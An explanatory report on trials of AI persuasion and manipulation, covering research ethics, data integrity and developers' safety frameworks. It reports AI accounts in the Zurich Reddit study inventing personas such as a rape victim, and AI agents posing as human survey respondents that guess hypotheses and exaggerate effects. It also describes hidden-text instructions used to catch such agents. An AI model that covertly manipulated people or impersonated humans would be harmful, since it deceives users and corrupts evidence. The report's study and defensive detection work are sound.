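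If researchers can make a feature of the conversation more likely but can't guarantee it, they can estimate its effect by dividing the effect of assignment by how much assignment changed the feature, as Velez and colleagues did with exposure to covert arguments. But a prompt that reduces praise may also make the chatbot's replies colder or shorter, and the estimated effect of reducing praise would then include the effects of those changes too.

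## Setting ethical limits on the harm a trial may cause

Researchers may not cause serious harm, such as self-harm or ruinous debt, just to test an AI. They have to measure a milder effect and then judge how far the result applies to the serious harm.

### The rules for research on people

The Belmont Report, which a US government commission published in 1979, sets out three principles. Respect for persons means that people decide for themselves whether to take part, and that those who can't fully make that decision, such as children, get extra protection. Beneficence means keeping risks low and justifying any that remain by the expected benefits. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. Akbulut and colleagues cite the report to explain why their trial of Gemini 3 Pro couldn't ethically cause real harm.

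In the United States, an ethics board reviews most university research on people. Which rules apply depends largely on whether a study poses only minimal risk, meaning no more than people face in daily life or routine tests. Boards can exempt some low-risk studies, including brief, harmless experiments on adults' behavior, from most of the federal rules. "Exempt" means a study fits a category listed in those rules, not that a full board examined it and found it safe.

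The daily-life standard, which compares a trial's risks with those of everyday life, is awkward to apply to AI. If millions of people already get bad financial advice from chatbots, a trial that gives such advice adds no unusual risk, but giving it on purpose may still be wrong.

Informed consent means telling people what will happen, what the risks are, and that they can leave. Researchers testing manipulation can't reveal everything in advance without distorting the result. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception if the study is valuable, no honest design would work, and severe distress is unlikely. Researchers must then explain the deception as early as they can, which is one purpose of debriefing. They can also ask people beforehand to accept that some information may be false, without saying which.

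The federal rules mainly cover research that the government funds or conducts, so a company that pays for its own trial may not need outside review. Google DeepMind's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, an internal board chaired by independent academics, reviewed the company's trial. Outside chairs make the board more independent, but it still belongs to a company with a commercial interest in the model. Working with a university can add a second review.

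### Substitutes for serious harm

Each substitute makes a trial safer but leaves a question unanswered.

| Substitute | Example | What researchers can't learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented product or charity | People give up a bonus for a supplement that doesn't exist | Whether people would have checked the product first |
| Small stakes | People can lose at most $3 | Whether they would risk their savings |
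| Belief that researchers can correct | An AI promotes a conspiracy theory, then another rebuts it | How long the belief would have lasted, and what it would have led to |
| Intention instead of an act | "How likely would you be to stop taking this medicine?" | Whether anyone would stop |
| Test of a safeguard | Everyone talks to a persuasive AI, and half get a warning first | How much harm the AI does compared with no AI |
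| Reduced exposure | A random half of a companion app's users take a month off | What happens when people start using it |
| Harm that occurs anyway | Researchers study incident reports and chat logs | Whether the AI caused the harm |

Using invented products in a study can remove a normal defense against manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues told participants that the study was a partnership with local non-profits, which didn't exist, and stopped them from leaving the browser window to look the non-profits up. In ordinary life, a quick search might have exposed the fraud. The small sums at stake may also have made people less careful than they would be with their savings. Both features could make the AI look more effective at getting money than it would be outside the study.

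Costello and colleagues used mock social media posts to avoid causing people to publish conspiracy theories. They cite evidence that stated willingness to share posts is a useful guide to real sharing. This evidence doesn't show that stated willingness is an equally good guide just after a persuasive conversation.

A trial of a safeguard can still expose people to harm, because the comparison group uses the AI without the safeguard. This is easiest to defend when people already use that AI, because the trial then protects half of the participants and leaves the others no worse off. It is harder to defend when researchers build a more dangerous AI for the trial.

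Reducing exposure is often the best way to study a suspected long-term harm, because it removes a possible danger. But the effects of stopping aren't the exact opposite of the effects of starting. People who give up a companion chatbot may miss it for a few weeks, which could hide a benefit of stopping, and harm that took a year to develop may not disappear in a month. The people willing to stop may also be the least attached.

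These methods have different weaknesses, so agreement between several of them is more convincing than a large result from one. For example, a chatbot might sell people bad products in an imaginary shop, and real users who are randomly chosen to lose access to it might make fewer bad purchases than those who keep it. Neither the imaginary setting nor the effects of stopping could easily explain both findings.

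### How three trials handled the risk

All three of these trials exposed people to an AI with a one-sided aim, but they protected participants differently.

| | Gemini 3 Pro manipulation trial | Conspiracy promotion | Eight weeks of covert persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer | Google DeepMind's internal board | MIT, which deemed the trial exempt | Yale and Columbia, which both deemed it exempt |
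| What participants heard first | A cover story, such as a test of an investment platform | Some information might be inaccurate | They might encounter persuasive information |
| Main limit on harm | Invented products and small sums | Only people already unsure about their theory | One or two sentences, at most once per conversation |
| Afterwards | Video, text and a compulsory quiz | Written disclosure and a corrective chat | No debriefing described |

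An eight-week attempt to change people's politics without their noticing can be defended as exempt research because participants had agreed to possible persuasion, and the topic was an economic policy, where a small change of opinion does an individual little direct harm. The case for telling them afterwards is still strong, because someone who doesn't know that an assistant argued one side has no reason to reconsider what it said.

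In the social media pilot by Velez and colleagues, described earlier, such influence lasted for weeks. The gap in attitudes between people who heard a favorable account and those who heard a balanced one was still 0.06 to 0.08 SD in surveys five to eight weeks after the first. After about nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant. At eight weeks, people who had heard the favorable account were still about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

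### Does debriefing undo the effect?

The best evidence here comes from the conspiracy trials. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief to below its starting level. In the second, which used the standard version of GPT-4o, the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemtrails to control behavior rose from 49 to 99 during the first conversation and fell to 10 after the second.

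In the fourth experiment, people whom the AI had argued out of a theory also had a corrective chat, and their belief stayed low. The correction therefore didn't just make participants reject whatever the first AI had told them.

The correction may still have left some effects in place. In an exploratory analysis, promoting one theory also raised belief in others that the AI hadn't discussed. Trust in generative AI rose too, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured these changes only before the correction, so someone could have left the study no longer believing in chemtrails but more inclined to believe other conspiracy theories.

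Nobody checked whether the correction lasted, and it may not have. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave people invented scores on a task. Even after learning that the scores were false, people given high scores still rated their own ability higher. An explanation that also described how such impressions can persist worked better.

Google DeepMind's quiz could check that participants understood the debriefing, but not that their opinions had returned to normal, because they gave their final ratings before the debriefing.

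Researchers can test debriefing without leaving anyone deceived. They could give every participant a written correction and randomly assign half of them to a corrective chat as well. A month later, they could ask participants about the false belief and correct it again where necessary. They should also email the correction, because people who close the browser early won't see a debriefing on the last page.

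### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A dispute in 2025 made clear that debriefing can't replace consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team secretly used AI accounts to reply to 1,061 posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions.

The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the AI, which the researchers assigned to posts at random. One received only the post. Another also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had guessed from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third was trained on comments that had previously changed someone's view. For each post, the AI wrote 16 replies, a language model chose one, and a researcher checked it before it was posted.

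Some of the accounts invented personal histories. They posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to the moderators' message in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

Posters said an AI reply had changed their view in 18% of cases when the AI had personal data, 17% when it did not, and 9% with the version trained on earlier comments. The figure for ordinary human comments was 3%.

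The team weighed the risk against the scientific value of these results, so that value matters ethically. The comparison with humans wasn't randomized, because forum members chose which posts to answer. The team also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because they had since been deleted, which could bias the comparison if the AI's replies affected who deleted a post. Guessing people's personal traits, the most intrusive step, made no detectable difference. The 95% intervals were 13% to 25% with the guessed traits and 12% to 23% without them.

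Critics objected mainly to the lack of consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst argues that taking part in research is a service, so people must be told about the risks even when these are low. Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the moderators would have refused permission. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they often help researchers but couldn't accept the active manipulation of members.

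Other critics pointed to harm to the forum itself. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. Consent from individual posters wouldn't have addressed this concern, because other members read the replies too.

The researchers defended the study by saying that the people whose posts they answered had asked for counterarguments, that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study impossible, and that the research team had checked every comment for harm. They apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but maintained that the topic was important enough to justify it.

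The people who posted had asked for arguments, but not for invented testimony about rape. The claim that secrecy was necessary is stronger, because labeling each comment as AI-written would have changed how people responded. But the researchers could have asked the moderators to help recruit members willing to receive some unlabeled AI replies over the following months. Those volunteers might have been more suspicious than other members, so the result would have been less realistic. Velez and colleagues accepted a similar loss of realism when they mentioned persuasion in their consent form.

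The researchers said in their summary that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But a university spokeswoman told Retraction Watch that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" in April 2024 and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding. According to Swissinfo, the university also said that the lead researcher began the experiment only after leaving in September.

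The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It first told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that blocking publication would be disproportionate. Soon afterwards, it said the results would not be published, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and threatened legal action. The researchers later apologized again and permanently retired the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The university also promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future experiments.

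### Excluding people at risk

Researchers often exclude people a trial might hurt. For example, Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical illnesses, and Akbulut and colleagues left the study of the exploitation of vulnerable groups to future research.

Excluding people at higher risk protects them but can make an AI look safer than it is. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users have a history of severe depression, and the chatbot seriously harms 2% of them but only 0.1% of other users. Overall, it seriously harms about 0.2% of users. Even a trial large enough to measure such a rare harm would find a rate of only 0.1%, about half the true figure, if it excluded the first group. Screening also misses people who don't disclose a condition or don't know they have one.

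Excluding the people most at risk also conflicts with the principle of justice if they never benefit from the research. Researchers can sometimes include them, with a clinician available, in trials of a safeguard or of reduced exposure, because the change should help them. Researchers shouldn't use the same argument to justify testing whether a manipulative chatbot makes depressed people worse.

### Watching conversations and deciding when to stop

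In a live conversation, researchers can't know in advance what either side will write. Velez and colleagues built a platform that instantly alerted the team to unsafe exchanges so that they could respond. In the social media pilot, the assistant also had instructions to stop arguing its position if participants showed distress and to tell them where to get help. Luettgau and colleagues blocked harmful advice before participants saw it.

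These measures change what the trial tests, because ordinary users may have no such protection. Researchers can recover some of the lost information by counting how often they stepped in. A check also works only if reviewers look for the right problem. In the Zurich study, a researcher read every comment, but one in which the AI posed as a rape victim still appeared on the forum.

A longer trial also needs a stopping rule, which sets in advance how much harm will pause the trial. Suppose 1% of people normally have a mental health crisis in a given month, and 300 people use a companion chatbot for a month. Researchers would expect three crises even if the chatbot were harmless.

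| Pause the trial at | Chance of pausing if the chatbot is harmless | Chance of pausing if it triples the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 crises | 8% | 89% |
| 8 crises | 1% | 68% |

The lower limit is usually better, because a needless pause does less harm than missing a danger. Even with that limit, at least six people have a crisis before the trial stops, so a rule based on counts isn't enough. A single suicide attempt should lead to an immediate review. Someone outside the research team should decide whether the trial continues, since the researchers have an interest in finishing it.

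Stopping a trial early for harm also tends to make the estimate of that harm too high, because a trial is most likely to stop when chance has made the harm look unusually large. Small trials that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate effects in the same way.

### Are reviewers too lax or too strict?

The Zurich case supports the view that review is too lax. The committee noticed the main problems, but its advice was not binding. Companies can review their own trials, and a study of covert persuasion can qualify as exempt. Review tends to focus on individual participants, but the damage on Reddit extended to a whole community. Under American federal rules, boards should not count among a study's risks the long-range effects of applying its results, such as a campaign learning how to persuade voters.

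The opposite complaint is that ethics review blocks evidence the public needs. A company can change a chatbot for millions of people overnight without asking an ethics board, but a university researcher needs a board's approval to compare the old and new versions in 1,000 volunteers. If the board refuses, people still get the new chatbot, but nobody learns whether it harms them. Even some critics of the Zurich team want more experiments. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias condemn the team's study but defend this kind of research when researchers do it openly.

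Companies are free to offer chatbots to the public, which is a good reason to approve trials of chatbots that people already use, if participants consent. But a company's freedom to do something doesn't make it right, so it is a poor reason to let researchers build a more harmful chatbot or skip consent. Published cases can't show whether ethics boards more often block acceptable trials or approve harmful ones, because blocked trials never produce papers. Boards could help by publishing anonymous summaries of the trials they refuse or change.

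## Protecting the data and reporting the trial

A well-designed trial can still go wrong once it starts. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts about problems they had encountered while running uplift studies. They had contacted 53. Of the 16 they interviewed, 14 worked at American institutions and only one worked at an AI company. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Six studies concerned biology. The experts didn't expect to publish three of the studies, for commercial or security reasons.

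Paskov and colleagues grouped the problems into nine challenges and rated how far each is peculiar to language models:

| Rating | Challenges |
| --- | --- |
| Peculiar to language models | The model changes during the study |
| Familiar from other trials, but the usual remedies fall short | Choosing a control; differences in skill with AI; AI use or shared knowledge in the control group; participants' expectations |
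| Familiar, and the usual remedies mostly work | Realistic tasks; recruiting the right people; documentation; applying results to later models |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgment. A search engine or an app can also change during a trial, so even the difference in the top row may be one of degree.

### The provider changes the model

One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing far more requests than when the team designed its study, even though the model's name hadn't changed. Updates can also change how persuasive a model is. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o and found that they differed in persuasiveness.

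Suppose 60% of people succeed at a task with a model before an update and 40% succeed after it. A trial that runs before and after the update might find a 50% success rate, which describes neither version. The comparison with a control group is still fair if the update reaches everyone at once. If it reaches only one of two chatbots being compared, researchers can't separate its effect from the difference between the chatbots.

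Researchers can detect changes to the model by sending it the same prompts every day and looking for differences in the length or tone of its replies, or in what it refuses. They can prevent changes by requesting a fixed version from the provider or running an open model on their own servers. They should also store the version name with every reply. If the model is updated anyway, they can estimate the effect separately before and after the update, as long as they were randomizing people to both groups throughout.

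### Control participants use AI, or learn from people who have it

The control group in an AI trial can open a free chatbot in another window, whereas the control group in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. If those people are typical, the control group's success rate rises to 25%, and the effect appears to be 15 points instead of 20.

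Pasted text and visits to AI websites can reveal when participants use AI against the study's rules. Some experts also recommend an amnesty at the end of the study, when participants can admit to using AI without losing pay. To prevent cheating, researchers can lend participants laptops that block AI sites. Bonuses for good work make cheating more tempting, but without them people may not try as hard as they would outside the study.

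Some experts would remove the cheaters from the data, which can create a new bias. If the quarter who cheated would all have failed on their own, removing them leaves 20 successes among 75 people, or 27%, and the effect appears to be 13 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends comparing all participants by the group they were assigned to, then, as a secondary check, estimating the effect on people who followed their assignment.

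Participants can also pass on what the AI taught them. Researchers may notice that control participants who know someone in the AI group do better than the rest. They can keep the groups apart, or randomize whole classes instead of individuals. Randomizing classes takes more people, because classmates tend to have similar results. The required sample grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between classes. With classes of 20 and ρ = 0.05, the trial needs almost twice as many people.

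In laboratories, participants can affect each other's results through mistakes as well as by sharing knowledge. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of a participant who contaminates a shared workspace and ruins other people's samples.

### One group drops out, or the model disobeys

Researchers should count dropouts in each group while the trial is running. If 50 of 500 people have left the control group and 80 of 500 have left the AI group, chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about 1 trial in 200. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to decide in advance what level of dropout will trigger a review, and to treat unequal dropout as a possible sign of harm. If researchers notice the gap early, they have time to repair a slow chatbot or contact the people who left.

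The model may also fail to deliver the treatment. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it often argued against the theories. Researchers can catch this by piloting the prompts and checking transcripts from the first day. If the model still refuses some participants, those participants should stay in the main comparison, because refusals may depend on what a person believes or asks. The paper should give the refusal rate for each group.

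### Participants who let AI answer for them

A participant in the free-bus trial could paste the chatbot's arguments into ChatGPT and send back ChatGPT's reply. The trial would then partly measure how one AI responds to another.

In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) describe a pilot study on the recruitment platform Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Copying or pasting doesn't prove AI use, but one answer included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". They also cite a study in which up to 24% of crowdworkers used a language model after researchers asked them not to.

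Asking participants not to use AI and blocking copy and paste both reduce AI use somewhat. Researchers can also collect spoken answers or show instructions as images, although many AI tools can now read screenshots. In trials where participants talk to a partner, a warning about AI use may make them suspect that their partner is an AI.

### Fully automated respondents

An AI agent can also complete a whole survey on its own. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one from OpenAI's o4-mini model and gave it an invented age, income and political party, and a memory of its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. Each survey cost about 5 cents to complete, while a typical one might pay $1.50.

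Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because agents can respond to the treatment. Westwood gave the agent an experiment testing whether people are more likely to support a military strike if the target is not a democracy. In an earlier study, 50% of people supported striking a non-democracy and 41% supported striking a democracy, a gap of 9 points. The agent's figures were 57% and 23%, a gap of 34 points. The agent usually guessed the hypothesis, and its answers matched the hypothesis. In a second experiment, on welfare, it exaggerated the effect by only 3 points.

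If a share f of the sample consists of agents, the trial will find:

(1 − f) × effect on people + f × effect on agents

If agents made up 10% of the sample, the 9-point gap would grow to 11.5 points. If the treatment had no effect on people, the agents alone would create a gap of 3.4 points.

Westwood's study shows what an agent can do but doesn't estimate how many agents are taking surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that checks identities, devices and past behavior. This is a fair objection, though one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Westwood also generated most of the answers without the part of the program that imitates typing and mouse movements, so the 99.8% figure is weak evidence of how the agent would do on tests that track typing.

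### How far to trust detection

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests caught many agents and few people:

- **Typing.** The software flags typing that is too fast or too even, too few keystrokes, and unusual pasting.
- **Superhuman knowledge.** A question asks for something that AI can do easily and almost no person can.
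- **Hidden instructions (two tests).** Transparent text, which an agent can read but a person can't see, asks for an unlikely answer.
- **reCAPTCHA.** Google's tool scores whether a visitor behaves like a person.

| Who took the survey | Failed at least one of the five tests |
| --- | --- |
| People in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
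| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) | 41.0% |
| Commercial AI agents working alone | 100% |
| Commercial AI agents with some human help | 67% to 100% |

These failure rates aren't the shares of AI agents, because the tests make mistakes in both directions. A better estimate is:

(share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of agents caught − false-alarm rate)

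If the tests catch every agent, the estimated share of agents is about 4% on Prolific and 40% on MTurk. If they catch only 67%, the estimates rise to 6% and 60%. But people at home may paste text or look up answers more often than supervised people do. If this raised the false-alarm rate to 6%, the estimate for Prolific would be zero.

An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that the tests never caught. The agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned. That makes fraud for money unlikely for now, but the cost could fall, and someone who wanted to distort a political study might accept the loss.

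A study funded by Prolific found less AI use. Its detector flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The researchers recruited people with high approval ratings, which may partly explain the low figures. In validation, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people, but with so few human surveys, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.4%. Westwood points out that outside researchers can't test the detector. Both studies still found far more suspicious responses on MTurk than elsewhere.

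A flagged response may also come from a dishonest person. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people who buy and sell survey accounts and whose poor English can make them look like bots.

Detection is therefore better for judging a sample than one person. If 2% of 1,000 respondents are agents, tests that catch every agent but wrongly flag 2.4% of real people would flag 20 agents and about 24 real people. Researchers should run the tests before random assignment. If they run them afterwards, and a dull control chat has led more people in that group to let an AI take over, the exclusions will remove different kinds of people from each group.

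Openly advertised surveys need extra care. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that had 32 responses after three weeks and 2,334 a week later, most of them apparently written by AI. Sending each participant a personal invitation link makes this much harder. Researchers who use a commercial panel can ask how it verifies identities, how many surveys each member takes, and whether anyone has reported a member for using AI.

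### Preregistration in practice

A useful preregistration names one main outcome, the sample size, the analysis and the rules for excluding people. For an AI trial, it should also specify what the researchers will do if the model changes or refuses a request, or if people in the control group use it. Otherwise they will have to decide after seeing which choice favors their hypothesis.

Readers should check that the study was registered before the data were collected, and compare the registration with the paper. A departure from the plan isn't necessarily a fault. Velez and colleagues, for example, changed their platform partway through the field experiment, but they did so for every group and reported it. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers who change the main outcome to report the original one as well.

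### What the standards ask authors to report

One expert complained to Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports often leave out basic facts about uplift studies: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" (Developers' secrecy also affects how far their risk evidence can be trusted.)

Two documents from 2025 and 2026 try to fix this. *Principles and Guidelines* has 33 guidelines for trials of AI. *STREAM* is mainly a standard for reporting benchmarks, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies in chemistry and biology.

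| Subject | The 33 guidelines | The STREAM appendix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | Target population, skill with AI, and every exclusion with its reason | Recruitment, background, and what "novice" means |
| AI condition | Prompts, and whether results are sensitive to changes in the AI | Models, safeguards, extra tools, and training in using AI |
| Compliance | Who used AI, and results for everyone as assigned | Steps against cheating and contamination, and notable cases |
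| Task and results | One main outcome, with effect sizes and confidence intervals | How the researchers chose the task, and what the study is too small to show |
| Harms | All harms in each group, including non-significant ones | Not covered |
| Openness | Registration, departures from it, data and code | Only as much task detail as is safe to publish |
| Interests | Funding, free access to models, and who controlled publication | Not covered |

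The guidelines also rank openness in four levels: researchers disclose what they did, share the materials, have an outsider verify them, or have others repeat the work. *Principles and Guidelines* cites evidence that about a quarter of articles in fields that require data and code sharing contain serious coding errors. It also cites a project in which 74% of reanalyses of the same data reached the original conclusion, but only 34% came close to the original numerical result.

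It also suggests stating the main result in one sentence that names the people, the AI condition, the effect, the comparison and the period. For the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the sentence could read: "Among active users of a chatbot platform in three American states, assignment to eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions on basic income by 0.034 SD (95% interval 0.000 to 0.069), compared with the unmodified assistant." A claim such as "AI persuades voters" omits the comparison and the period.

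Nobody has yet shown that following the 33 guidelines improves trials. A paper can report everything and still describe a bad study, so readers also have to judge the design.

### A checklist for reading a trial

| Question | A failure it can catch |
| --- | --- |
| Does the paper give the model version, prompts and dates? | An update makes the model refuse more often halfway through |
| How many control participants used AI? | A quarter use it secretly, and a 20-point effect looks like 15 |
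| Could participants share what they learned? | Classmates pass the AI's advice to the control group |
| How many people left each group, or were excluded from it? | Researchers exclude people for typing to a voice chatbot, a rule that can't affect the text group |
| How often did the model refuse or disobey? | A model with orders to promote conspiracy theories argues against them |
| How and when did the researchers check that respondents were human? | AI agents guess the hypothesis and exaggerate the effect |
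| Does the main outcome match the registration? | Researchers test twelve outcomes and feature the only significant one |
| Does the main analysis compare people as assigned? | Lonely people use a chatbot more, so it seems to cause loneliness |
| What did the control group get? | One-sided cards also persuade people, so the AI's effect looks small |
| Which effects does the confidence interval leave open? | A paper reports no substantial uplift when AI could have doubled the success rate |
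| Did the trial measure what the paper makes claims about? | A prompt changes opinions but wins fewer signatures than other prompts |
| Who paid, and can outsiders check the tools? | A company reports little AI use on survey platforms, using a detector that nobody else can test |

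## Using trial results to judge frontier AI risk

A sound trial estimates how much a model affects people, but someone still has to decide whether the effect is small enough to release the model. Several large developers have published rules for such decisions in safety frameworks, which cover severe risks from their most capable ("frontier") models.

### From a named risk to a decision

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) shows how these rules work. It has four main parts:

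- **Named risks.** The company lists ways a model could contribute to severe harm. They include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research.
- **Capability thresholds.** For each risk, the company describes what a model would have to be able to do to make severe harm possible if it had no safeguards. It calls this a critical capability level.
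- **Evidence.** Benchmarks, expert red-teaming and sometimes trials show how close a model is to that level. The company also sets an alert threshold, which should give warning if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.
- **A decision.** If a model reaches no critical level, the company considers the risk acceptable. If it reaches one, the company has to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model to the public.

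The April 2026 version added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. The new thresholds cover weapons and loss of human control but not manipulation. A chatbot that manipulated many people in moderately harmful ways could therefore stay below every threshold in the framework, although the company's other policies would still apply.

### Where manipulation stands

Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical level for manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably follow. The company calls the level exploratory and doesn't say how large a change counts as substantial. It still assesses the risk separately. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, devotes about 15 pages to manipulation,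 up from about three in the Gemini 3 Pro report a year earlier. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for persuasion in its 2024 and 2025 versions because the company thought the ability was not yet well enough understood. Leaving persuasion out lets a company avoid setting a threshold that nobody can justify, but it also means that no trial result on persuasion, however alarming, would oblige the company to act under its framework.

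The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to assess four risks from their most capable models: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, committing themselves to assess manipulation when their own frameworks didn't require it.

### Gemini 3 Pro, from trial to release

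Google's decision to release Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 shows how a company can use a trial in this process.

| Step | What Google did |
| --- | --- |
| Named risk | Someone misuses the model to manipulate people on a large scale |
| Threshold | A critical level defined in words, and an alert threshold whose value the report doesn't give |
| Evidence | A trial with 610 British adults: 421 talked to a chatbot told to persuade them, and 189 read flashcards |
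| Result | Gemini 3 Pro did better than the cards on most measures, but not significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Conclusion | The results did not come near the alert threshold, so the model had not reached the critical level |

The comparison with flashcards fits the framework because Google DeepMind defines additional harm relative to a world without generative AI. The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro instead tests whether the new model is worse than the old one.

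Trials that compare each new model only with the previous one can miss a growing risk. If the 421 people were split evenly between the two models, each model had about 210. For an outcome that 40% of people show, a trial of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 13 percentage points or more. Suppose each new model raises the share of people persuaded by 5 points. Each comparison would have only about an 18% chance of detecting the difference, yet after four releases the effect would have grown by 20 points. Comparing every model with the same cards, as Google also did, makes this gradual increase easier to see.

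### Could the same effects have led to another conclusion?

Outsiders can't check whether the results were far below the alert threshold without knowing its value. Google DeepMind's later trial with 10,101 people, described earlier, shows how much the value matters. It measured six changes in belief and six behaviors. This table counts how many of the odds ratios for the model told to manipulate, compared with flip cards, would exceed various imaginary thresholds:

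| Imaginary alert threshold | Belief outcomes above it | Behavioral outcomes above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Odds ratio of 1.3 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Odds ratio of 2 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Odds ratio of 3 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Odds ratio of 5 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The critical level requires a change in both beliefs and behavior. The model would not have set off an alert with a threshold of 2 for each, but it would have in both policy and finance with a threshold of 1.3.

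The conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level still seems reasonable. The effects on behavior were small, and moving a few pounds or signing a petition is far from severe harm. But the conclusion rests on a judgment about how small effects in a study relate to large harms outside it, and the trial can't show whether that judgment is right. King cautions that behavior in the company's laboratory studies doesn't necessarily predict behavior in the real world, so the danger could be smaller or larger than the trial suggests.

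### What a ranking of models adds

A developer usually tests only its own models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* compares models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In each experiment, some participants talked to a chatbot about either a $15 minimum wage or lower college tuition for illegal immigrants, while a control group saw something unrelated.

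In the first experiment, from August 2025, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate arguing for the tuition policy instead of talking to a chatbot. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points. The four chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average, and the least persuasive, Grok 4, raised it by 18.8. The chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words in a conversation, so part of its advantage may come from giving people more to read.

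The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models, and every chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The researchers also randomized whether the chatbot had a basic instruction to persuade or the instruction to use facts and evidence that had worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*. The table shows how far the share of people supporting the policy moved toward the chatbot's side, in percentage points:

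| Model | Both prompts | Basic prompt | Prompt to use facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude came first and Grok last overall, but GPT-5 came first with the basic prompt and last with the prompt to use facts. The table's standard errors are 2 to 5 points, so many of the gaps could be due to chance. GPT-5's drop is more convincing because GPT-4.1 showed a similar one in the first experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7 points. A ranking therefore applies to particular combinations of model and prompt, and a company that tested GPT-5 only with the prompt to use facts would have underestimated it badly.

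Ranking models within one trial is more reliable than comparing results from separate trials, which may differ in their participants, topics and control groups. Such a ranking can also inform a release decision. If a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards, since releasing another capable model may then add little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company follows it, each can cite the others' models to justify its own release, and the total risk may still be unacceptable.

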